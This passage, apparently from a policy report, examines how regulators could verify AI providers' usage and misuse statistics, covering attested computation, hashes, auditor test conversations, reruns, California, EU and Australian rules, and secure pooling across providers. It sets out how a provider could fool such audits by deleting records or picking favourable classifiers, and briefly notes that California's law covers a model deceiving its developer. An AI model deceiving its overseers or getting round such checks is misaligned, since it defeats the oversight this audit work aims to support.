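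Google's system processes real traffic from an AI product, though not from a chatbot. An outsider can verify that no Google employee could read the transcripts during processing and that the program added the promised noise. The outsider still has to trust the chip maker, which *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) assumes is not colluding with Google. The paper also warns that the timing of programs or the length of encrypted files can leak information, and that the system doesn't keep out fake inputs. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a later design that adds cryptographic protection so that less depends on any single party.

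For a regulator, the more serious gap is that the attestation covers privacy but not accuracy. The list attached to each transcript doesn't include the prompt given to the language model, because the noise protects users whatever the prompt is. Google can therefore change the prompt freely, and even one that made the model file every complaint about the app under "other" would pass all the checks. A regulator could close this gap by requiring the provider to attest the prompt and the model as well.

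A chatbot provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic would also choose which conversations to put into the sealed environment, because it already holds readable conversations on its servers. Recorder's transcripts, by contrast, are on users' phones, which encrypt them before Google receives anything.

### Commitments made before the questions

A provider could send the regulator a hash of its records each day. A hash is a short string computed from the data that changes if anyone alters the data, and it reveals practically nothing about the conversations. If the regulator asked about bank impersonation a month later, the provider could not edit the earlier records to suit the question without detection, because the edited records would produce a different hash.

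However, a hash shows only that the records haven't changed since the provider created the hash. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which uses commitments to check a model's calculations, acknowledges the same weakness, because the party under inspection creates the commitment and nothing guarantees that it describes what happened.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to take the hashing out of the operator's hands. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would hash all the traffic and send the hashes to an auditor. The auditor could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the original data to a protected facility, which would check them without showing them to the auditor. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks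 catch at least one with a probability of:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the auditor has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in 1,000. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, so the method would work for very large services. The method is much less effective against rare omissions. The fraud ring's 6,000 letters are 0.006% of the month's conversations, so the auditor would need about 50,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one.

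Nobody has used this method on real AI traffic. Cankaya and colleagues have a design and have simulated part of it in software. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Inspectors would have to guard the building, because a single cable without a device would defeat the scheme. The operator would have to keep every original for as long as the agreement required, which conflicts with deletion rights and zero-retention contracts. If the rules allowed deletion, an operator could claim that a user had deleted any record it did not want to produce.

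### Test conversations from an auditor

An auditor could also pose as an ordinary customer, hold conversations whose correct labels it knows, and check how the provider classifies them. Godinot and colleagues analyse such test items in audits of whether an algorithm treats two groups equally. If the provider falsifies m of n answers, and each of k test items has a probability q of going unrecognised, the auditor detects the manipulation with a probability of:

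1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

In their example, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point in an audit of 400 answers by changing only two of them. The auditor would notice this less than 10% of the time with 20 test items that the provider can't recognise, and 63% of the time with 200.

Their solution is to make the provider answer many more questions than the auditor needs. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval lets the auditor read only some of the answers without the provider learning which. To be sure of passing, a provider then has to falsify far more answers, which makes the cheating easier to detect. Similarly, a regulator could have a provider's fraud classifier label 100,000 test conversations and read a few thousand of the labels without revealing which ones.

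This would show how the classifier performs on the test conversations. The regulator would still have to trust that the provider uses the same classifier, with the same settings, on its customers' conversations. Godinot and colleagues tested the method in experiments on fairness audits, not on chatbot traffic.

Test conversations are less useful for checking the published report. If the provider samples one conversation in 400, only two or three of an auditor's 1,000 test conversations would enter the analysis, and the minimum group size would probably hide them. An auditor who convincingly imitated a fraudster might also get the test accounts banned, and a provider that excludes banned accounts would then leave out the test conversations along with the real fraud.

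### Repeat runs by a second party

The simplest way to check the calculations is for a second party to run the provider's program on the same sample and compare the totals. Fixed categories should give nearly the same shares each time, but Clio forms different clusters on every run, so a mismatch between clusters would prove little.

An outsider wouldn't need to read the conversations to check the report. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), customers of an AI company recompute parts of its work inside a trusted execution environment and compare the results with the company's recorded values, allowing for small rounding differences. This can reveal a false calculation, but customers still depend on the company for the input data because it computes the hashes that identify that data.

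Repeating the analysis also doesn't reveal how the provider chose its method. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examines developers who train many models and present the one that suits them. An auditor who repeats the work with the same code and data gets the same model and sees nothing wrong. Similarly, rerunning the fraud classifier that gave the lowest figure of the five would confirm that figure exactly. *Adversarial Multiplicity* recommends that developers register their plan in advance, so that auditors can check whether the final model came from it. A provider could likewise name its classifier, sample and dates before it sees any results.

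No outsider reran the pilot's analysis, since the raw data stayed on Anthropic's servers. The closest thing to a rerun is the overlap between METR's project and Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. If the two teams reach similar conclusions, the wording of one team's questions is less likely to explain them. Both sets of conclusions would still depend on samples that Anthropic drew and on Claude's judgements.

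### Why records can still be missing

Suppose a provider deletes the fraud ring's 6,000 letters from its records before any check begins:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Attested computation | The approved program runs correctly on the remaining conversations |
| The provider's own hashes | They match the incomplete records |
| Hashes from devices on the cables | 3,200 random checks hit a missing letter about 17% of the time |
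| An auditor's test conversations | They reveal nothing unless the provider deleted some of them too |
| Repeat run | The second party gets the same incomplete answer |

A proof about a calculation covers only the data used in it. To find out whether data was left out, an auditor needs evidence from a source the provider doesn't control. The devices on the cables provide some of that evidence, but only for data centres that the auditor knows about.

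Users are another independent source because they can share their own chat histories. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, the study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, participants recruited through the site Clickworker uploaded their complete histories after software on their devices removed names and contact details. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users, and 7.7% of those conversations were about health.

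A collection of that size could reveal a large error in a provider's figure for a common use such as health questions. It can't replace the provider's records, because people who accept paid tasks online aren't typical users and people committing fraud won't donate their conversations. If a provider let people look up the hashes of their own conversations, donors could also check whether its records were complete for ordinary users.

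### What inspectors would need

Research on verifying international AI agreements deals with the same problem on a larger scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task in two. Inspectors must check the uses of AI chips that a country or company declares, confirming that the stated models produced the outputs and that any test results are correct. They must also establish that there are no undeclared uses, by accounting for all the work in known data centres and ruling out hidden ones.

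A usage report describes only declared use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that monitoring every running copy of a model is critical for many policy goals, but difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy. It suggests using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and closely monitoring that data centre. This can't work for models that anyone can download.

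To judge whether a usage report was complete, inspectors would need a list of every place where the provider's models run, the total output of each, and the share of that output that could have been sampled for the report. They could roughly check the totals with power meters and other sensors. If a provider's data centres had done twice as much work as its reports covered, the provider would have to explain the rest.

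Such accounting can reveal that a report omits a product, but a fraud ring uses too little compute for its omission to show. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. That cluster could write the ring's 6,000 letters in less than a hundredth of a second if each letter took 500 tokens. Baker and colleagues likewise limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

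Researchers have described six ways to verify an agreement on AI. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors. Without substantial further research, operators could probably evade these. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. They need less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. For usage reports, whistleblowers may be the most practical check on omissions, because several employees would probably have to know if a provider removed a category of misuse from its reports every quarter.

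## What regulators and international bodies receive and could ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their usage data voluntarily and can stop publishing any table at any time. A few governments also receive information under an agreement or a law, but so far it mostly concerns incidents and safety procedures, not what people do with the models.

### Australia's agreement with Anthropic

On 1 April 2026, Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum of understanding that mentions usage data. The two sides intend to cooperate by "drawing on Anthropic's Economic Index" to examine AI's effects on productivity and society, especially in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services (Australian Government, 2026). The memorandum has no legal effect and commits neither side to future arrangements.

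Anthropic (2026) used stronger wording in its announcement, promising that it "will share Anthropic Economic Index data with the Australian government". Officials can draw on a public dataset by downloading it themselves, whereas a promise to share suggests that Anthropic will deliver something, perhaps including unpublished figures. However, the announcement lists no tables or dates. The memorandum therefore does not amount to a reporting channel, though it allows the two sides to make separate, more specific arrangements later.

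Australia would need more detailed data than Anthropic has published to learn much about the four sectors. Anthropic's March report on the country covered only about 7,400 work conversations, just under half of its Australian sample. If 1% of those came from farming, that would be 74 conversations, and chance could move that number by almost a quarter in either direction. To reduce that margin to 5%, Anthropic would need about 1,500 farming conversations, which would require a sample of more than 300,000 conversations from Australia. A provider of Anthropic's size could probably draw such a sample, so the government could reasonably ask for one.

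Usage data appears only in the memorandum's economic section. The safety section covers exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute about models' capabilities and risks. Anthropic compares these exchanges to its arrangements with institutes in the US, the UK and Japan. Neither document mentions figures on misuse.

### California's reporting laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that run companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, the companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the office must post the data online. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service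 or productivity, so it may well apply to general-purpose chatbots.

A company can count its referrals exactly, but the count is hard to interpret. Suppose two services each have 10 million users, and 15,000 users of each write about suicide during the year. One shows each of them a hotline number once, and the other shows it after every worrying message, an average of 12 times per person. The first reports 15,000 referrals and the second 180,000, although their users are in equal danger. The law limits the report to the referral count and a description of the company's procedures. This excludes personal information, but also the number of users and the number of people who received a referral, which the office would need to compare the two services.

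An earlier version of the bill would have required different figures. According to a California Legislature analysis, companies would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and independent auditors would have checked their compliance. The second figure would have covered harm that starts with the chatbot, which the final law doesn't measure.

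California has since added a law on children and chatbots, SB 1119, but left the reporting duty unchanged. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It requires independent audits of child safety, but the state's attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*).

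Drafts of Adam's Law would have made more information available. One version, described in a California Legislature analysis, included an annual public report on the audits and a way for researchers to study anonymised, aggregated audit data. Legislators removed the annual report before the bill passed (CalMatters, 2026), and the official summary of the final law doesn't mention researcher access.

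The final law requires a company to keep the relevant records for at least three years once it has warned a parent that a child is in imminent danger, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. An investigator could then reconstruct a single case long after the company would normally have deleted the chat.

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public has no right to see the reports, but from 1 January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with anonymised and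 aggregated information.

Here the state aggregates the data, so its officials can examine each incident before adding up the totals, whereas a provider's usage report gives them only the totals. Legislators may still learn very little from the annual summary. If only two incidents occur in a year, the office may have to leave out almost every detail to keep the companies anonymous.

SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers stolen model weights or a loss of control, if they lead to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single event of certain kinds). The AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 would probably not have qualified, because people directed it and no known damage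 came near those limits. The deceptive dating apps and the surveillance system in Mali would probably not have qualified either. So even if every developer complied, California could learn little about ordinary misuse from SB 53.

California may broaden these duties. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent checks while models are in use. Newsom had also recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Such organisations could in principle check usage figures too. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, and argues that California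 must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Duties in the European Union

Stein and colleagues cite Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, on monitoring after release, and Article 73, on serious incidents, as existing examples of compulsory reporting. Both apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate article requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office.

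The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and to monitor their models after release. The code suggests several monitoring methods, including privacy-preserving analysis of logs, so a provider could use a system like Clio to meet this commitment. But the code has no standard table of usage figures, so the AI Office couldn't easily compare companies.

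### Bills that would let a regulator choose the measures

Some proposed laws would require regular safety statistics. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, January 2026) is a model law for US states. Each month, providers would have to assess the risk of harm to users and publish information about their chatbots. The state's attorney general would choose the measures.

The House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a federal version drafted in July, also requires monthly assessments but only quarterly publication. It names emotional dependence and compulsive use among the risks to assess, and gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, 12 months to set the measures. Neither text includes the measures, so nobody can yet tell how informative the results would be. If the FTC asked for "the share of users who are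 emotionally dependent", two companies with different classifiers could publish very different figures for identical users. To prevent this, the FTC would need to supply a definition, a set of test conversations and a required error range.

Other bills would require narrower reports. A Californian bill, described in GovBuddy's *AB 1988*, would require annual reports on "credible crisis expressions", statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. Companies would have to judge these from context, not from keywords alone. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), which compares bills as they stood in February, identifies proposals in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska for public reporting on safety procedures and incidents.

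### What international bodies collect

International bodies have less power to demand information. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative that produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they assess risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can compare companies' descriptions of their procedures, but the questionnaire isn't designed to collect regular figures on how people use the models.

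The UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research. Neither the panel nor the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written for governments, has the power to make companies hand over records. The report states that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, the same number OpenAI had published for ChatGPT alone in mid-2025. International assessments therefore already rely on providers' figures and repeat any errors in them, but international bodies have no regular way to request more data.

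### The argument for government access

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should take an active part in obtaining this information. Some of their five premises support aggregate reports more strongly than others.

They begin with the claim that tests before release can't fully predict harm, because harm depends on how people use a model and what they connect it to. For example, testing Claude alone could not have revealed that a company would use it to build more than 20 deceptive dating apps.

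The next premise, that companies hold the information governments lack, is true of conversations but less so of adoption. Stein and colleagues concede that a survey may be enough to estimate the number of users, and the US Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI. A survey can also cover users of every provider at once, as well as people who run downloaded models.

The third premise is that usage data becomes much more valuable when governments combine it with reports of harm. Suppose hospitals report 40 patients who took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice. The rate is one in 10,000 if people had 400,000 conversations about doses that year, but one in a million if they had 40 million. A health ministry might restrict such advice in the first case and only issue a warning in the second. This is probably the best reason to want aggregate figures, because the number of conversations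 is hard to get from incident reports or surveys. The rate would still be only a minimum, since hospitals won't hear of every case.

Monitoring after release has worked at least partly in other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines doctors' reports with data on whole populations, and can then add a warning to a drug or withdraw it. Accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. These examples mainly support incident reports, because an accident investigator studies one crash in detail. A closer parallel to an aggregate usage report is the data that Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) receives from payment companies. The ONS uses this data to track the economy rather than to detect theft.

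The last premise is that companies and outside researchers won't fill the gap on their own, whereas governments can compel answers, act as neutral recipients and pay for the follow-up. Anthropic's 2026 pilot showed that outsiders can ask their own questions, but only when a company invites them. But governments aren't always neutral, as in Mali, where the customer for the surveillance system was a state intelligence service.

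The five premises are good reasons to collect some usage data, especially on common activities and the number of conversations behind reported harms. They don't show that aggregates can replace incident reports, and Stein and colleagues recommend starting with incidents.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that companies will choose measures that make them look good. A law can let a regulator choose instead, as the People-First bills would. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 already lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to supply particular data. But officials may ask for the wrong thing, and a fixed measure can become outdated. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start with a few figures, check whether they are useful, and adjust the next request. A regulator that changes its measures should keep collecting the old ones for a while so that it can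 still follow the trend.

Companies also object that publishing usage figures broken down by industry would help their competitors. Stein and colleagues reply that limited publication may encourage useful competition. The objection is weaker now than in 2024, when they wrote, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since published many such figures. It still applies where one customer dominates. If one mining company produced 80% of a provider's mining traffic in a country, the sector's figure would reveal that company's use. A regulator could accept a broader category in such cases, or require every published figure to cover several customers.

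Governments could also use the reports to monitor groups, such as speakers of a minority language, without seeing anyone's name. Both People-First texts require a wiretap warrant before governments can compel access to chat logs, but neither bars them from requesting a table about a minority. A better safeguard would be to publish a list of permitted breakdowns and send the data to a statistics office rather than the police.

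The warrant rule would also make it harder to check the figures. Under federal law, a wiretap warrant requires probable cause to believe that someone is committing a particular serious crime. A regulator that wanted to check a provider's count could not get one, so it would have to rely on checks that don't force the provider to open its logs, such as test conversations or attested computation. The rule is probably still worth having, since a government with routine access to everyone's chats could do more harm than inaccurate figures would.

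False reassurance is harder to prevent. Suppose a country has ten investigators working on AI-assisted fraud, and a provider reports that 0.01% of conversations involve fraud. The government then moves eight of the investigators to other work. If the fraudsters were using business accounts or downloaded models, which the report didn't cover, the country would be less safe than if it had received no report. Providers can reduce this risk by stating beside each figure what traffic it covers and how large an operation could have escaped notice. But politicians tend to quote figures without such caveats, so a low misuse figure should never be the only reason to cut an investigation or relax a safeguard.

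Aggregate reports also need funding. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality, and independent auditors need money and access. For reports on chat usage, computing is a minor expense. Most of the money would go to the people who define categories, test classifiers and review results.

### A one-page report to an international body

Suppose the chat service with 100 million conversations a month agrees to report to an international body every quarter. It might send the following page, in which all the figures are invented:

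| Line | Entry for the quarter |
|---|---|
| Adoption by sector and country | Healthcare made up 3.1% of work conversations in Kenya (range 2.9% to 3.3%); a table for other sectors and countries follows |
| Prevalence of flagged requests | Requests for help with fraud: 0.05% of conversations (range 0.03% to 0.07%) |
| Accounts removed | 51,000, including 36,000 for fraud and 120 for weapons |
| Traffic excluded | Business accounts, access through other companies' clouds and zero-retention customers, together about 40% of conversations; banned accounts are included |
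| Changes in method | New fraud classifier since 1 August; on the same week of conversations, the old one gave 0.04% and the new one 0.05% |

The range for healthcare assumes a separate sample of 30,000 work conversations from Kenya and allows only for chance. The range for fraud also has to allow for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the provider analyses a million conversations and the classifier flags 1,450 of them. The classifier catches 90% of fraud, and in a test on 100,000 harmless conversations it wrongly flagged 100, or 0.1%. Correcting for these errors gives a true fraud rate of 0.05%. But the test is also subject to chance, so the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.12%, and this uncertainty accounts for most of the fraud range.

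A larger sample would therefore barely narrow the range. Even if the provider analysed all 300 million conversations from the quarter, the range would still be about 0.03% to 0.07%. To halve its width, the provider would need to test the classifier on several times as many harmless conversations. An international body that wants more precise figures should ask for that testing before it asks for a larger sample.

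Each line could support a decision, but none could verify compliance with an agreement on military or weapons use:

| Line | Decision it could support | Term it could not verify |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by sector and country | Where to fund training or issue guidance for medical staff | A ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons |
| Prevalence of flagged requests | Whether to give fraud more attention | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
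| Accounts removed | Whether to ask for incident reports on the 120 weapons cases | A promise to deny AI to a particular weapons institute |
| Traffic excluded | Whether to demand a separate report on business use | A ban on AI that selects military targets without human approval |
| Changes in method | Whether to treat a rise in fraud as real | A pledge to halve the military's use of AI for cyberattacks |

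The lines are more useful when read together. If the previous report gave 0.04% for fraud, a reader of the second line alone would think fraud had risen by a quarter. The last line shows that the new classifier accounts for the whole rise. Likewise, if removals for fraud doubled while the prevalence stayed the same, the provider might be catching more of a growing problem, or it might be closing accounts whose owners then open new ones.

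The line on excluded traffic lets the body estimate how much the overall fraud rate depends on what was left out. If the excluded 40% contained no fraud, the rate across all the provider's traffic would be 0.03%. If fraud were ten times as common there as in the rest, the overall rate would be 0.23%. The body can't narrow this range from the page alone, but it would know to ask for information about fraud in the excluded traffic.

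To verify the ban on target selection, inspectors would have to examine the weapon, its software and the army's procedures. An army's requests would be missing from the sample if it used a downloaded model or had access through a business contract. Even if the sample included them, a request for software that finds and ranks vehicles in aerial photographs could also come from a traffic planner. The conversations might not mention whether an officer approves each strike, since that depends on how the army operates.

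The page could still provide evidence of a violation. If the 120 accounts removed for weapons-related use included one from a banned institute, an incident report on that account could start an inquiry. A report with no such accounts would not be evidence that the institute had complied. Governments negotiating an agreement should therefore treat usage reports as a source of leads and write separate inspection rules for the terms that matter most.

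### Public release, one regulator or a pool

If the provider publishes the page, small countries get the same information as large ones, and it would be harder for the provider to give different governments different figures. But some lines are less suitable for publication. For example, a detailed breakdown of the weapons cases might help offenders.

A regulator that receives the page in confidence can ask for that breakdown and follow it up. If it has legal powers, it can also punish false answers. SB 53, for example, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but has no such rule for ordinary usage statistics. But everyone else then has to trust the regulator. Other countries may suspect that it protects its own companies or military, and they cannot examine the evidence.

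In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) favour confidential national registries built to international standards. Developers would register each advanced model before release and check the entry twice a year. An entry would describe the model, its test results and how the developer monitors it after release. These registries would give an international body a list of the models to ask about, but no figures on their use.

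An international body could also pool figures from several providers. EU chemical regulation is a partial precedent. As McKernon and colleagues describe, companies that make or import more than one tonne of a substance a year in the EU must register it with a single agency and explain how it is used. A similar rule for AI could apply only to companies with more than a certain number of users, so that small companies would not have to report. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses such a threshold, applying its strictest duties to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU.

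Pooling counts from several providers can reveal patterns that don't appear in any single provider's report. Suppose a fraud ring has 20 accounts with one provider, 15 with another and 25 with a third. If each provider leaves out groups of fewer than 50 accounts, all three reports omit the ring. If the body adds the counts before applying the minimum, it gets 60 and can publish the total. Pooling would also help small countries, whose users may be too few to appear in any one provider's tables.

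The providers don't have to show anyone their separate counts to make this work. Each pair of providers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose the first and second providers agree on 700, the first and third on 500, and the second and third on 300:

| Provider | Real count | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 + 700 + 500 = 1,220 |
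| Second | 15 | 15 − 700 + 300 = −385 |
| Third | 25 | 25 − 500 − 300 = −775 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

The random numbers cancel in the total, and the numbers the providers send reveal nothing about their counts beyond that total. Real systems use much larger random numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. The method needs at least three providers, because with two, each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's. This method would address much of the objection about commercial secrecy.

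It also has serious limits. The providers must count the same category in the same way, so it works for a fixed label such as "posing as a bank" but not for clusters that each company's software generates. If one provider's classifier counts twice as many accounts as it should, the body can't detect the error or trace it to that provider. The 60 accounts might belong to one ring or to 60 unconnected people. To find out, investigators would need to compare account details across companies, which is far more intrusive than adding up totals.

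Adding providers' user counts together counts people who use several services more than once. If one provider has 100 million users and another has 60 million, together they could have anywhere from 100 million to 160 million different users. A pool can add message counts without this problem, but it can't count different people unless the providers match their users' identities. Surveys are a better way to estimate the overlap. People who use several services also lose more privacy, because the epsilons of all those services add up.

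Finally, if the pool were voluntary and the providers with the weakest safeguards stayed out, the pooled misuse rate would be lower than the true rate. It might then rise when one of them joined, even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The body would have to publish the list of members with every figure and recalculate earlier totals whenever the list changed.

The five lines can go through different channels. Providers could publish adoption, excluded traffic and changes in method with little risk, since large companies already release much of this. A national regulator with legal powers is better placed to receive the details of weapons cases. Pooling providers' figures would help most in measuring the prevalence of common, well-defined kinds of misuse such as bank fraud, where offenders can spread their accounts over several companies and a shared definition is feasible. An international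 body could begin with a few of these categories and have each provider classify the same test conversations, which would show how much their classifiers disagree before anyone relied on the total.
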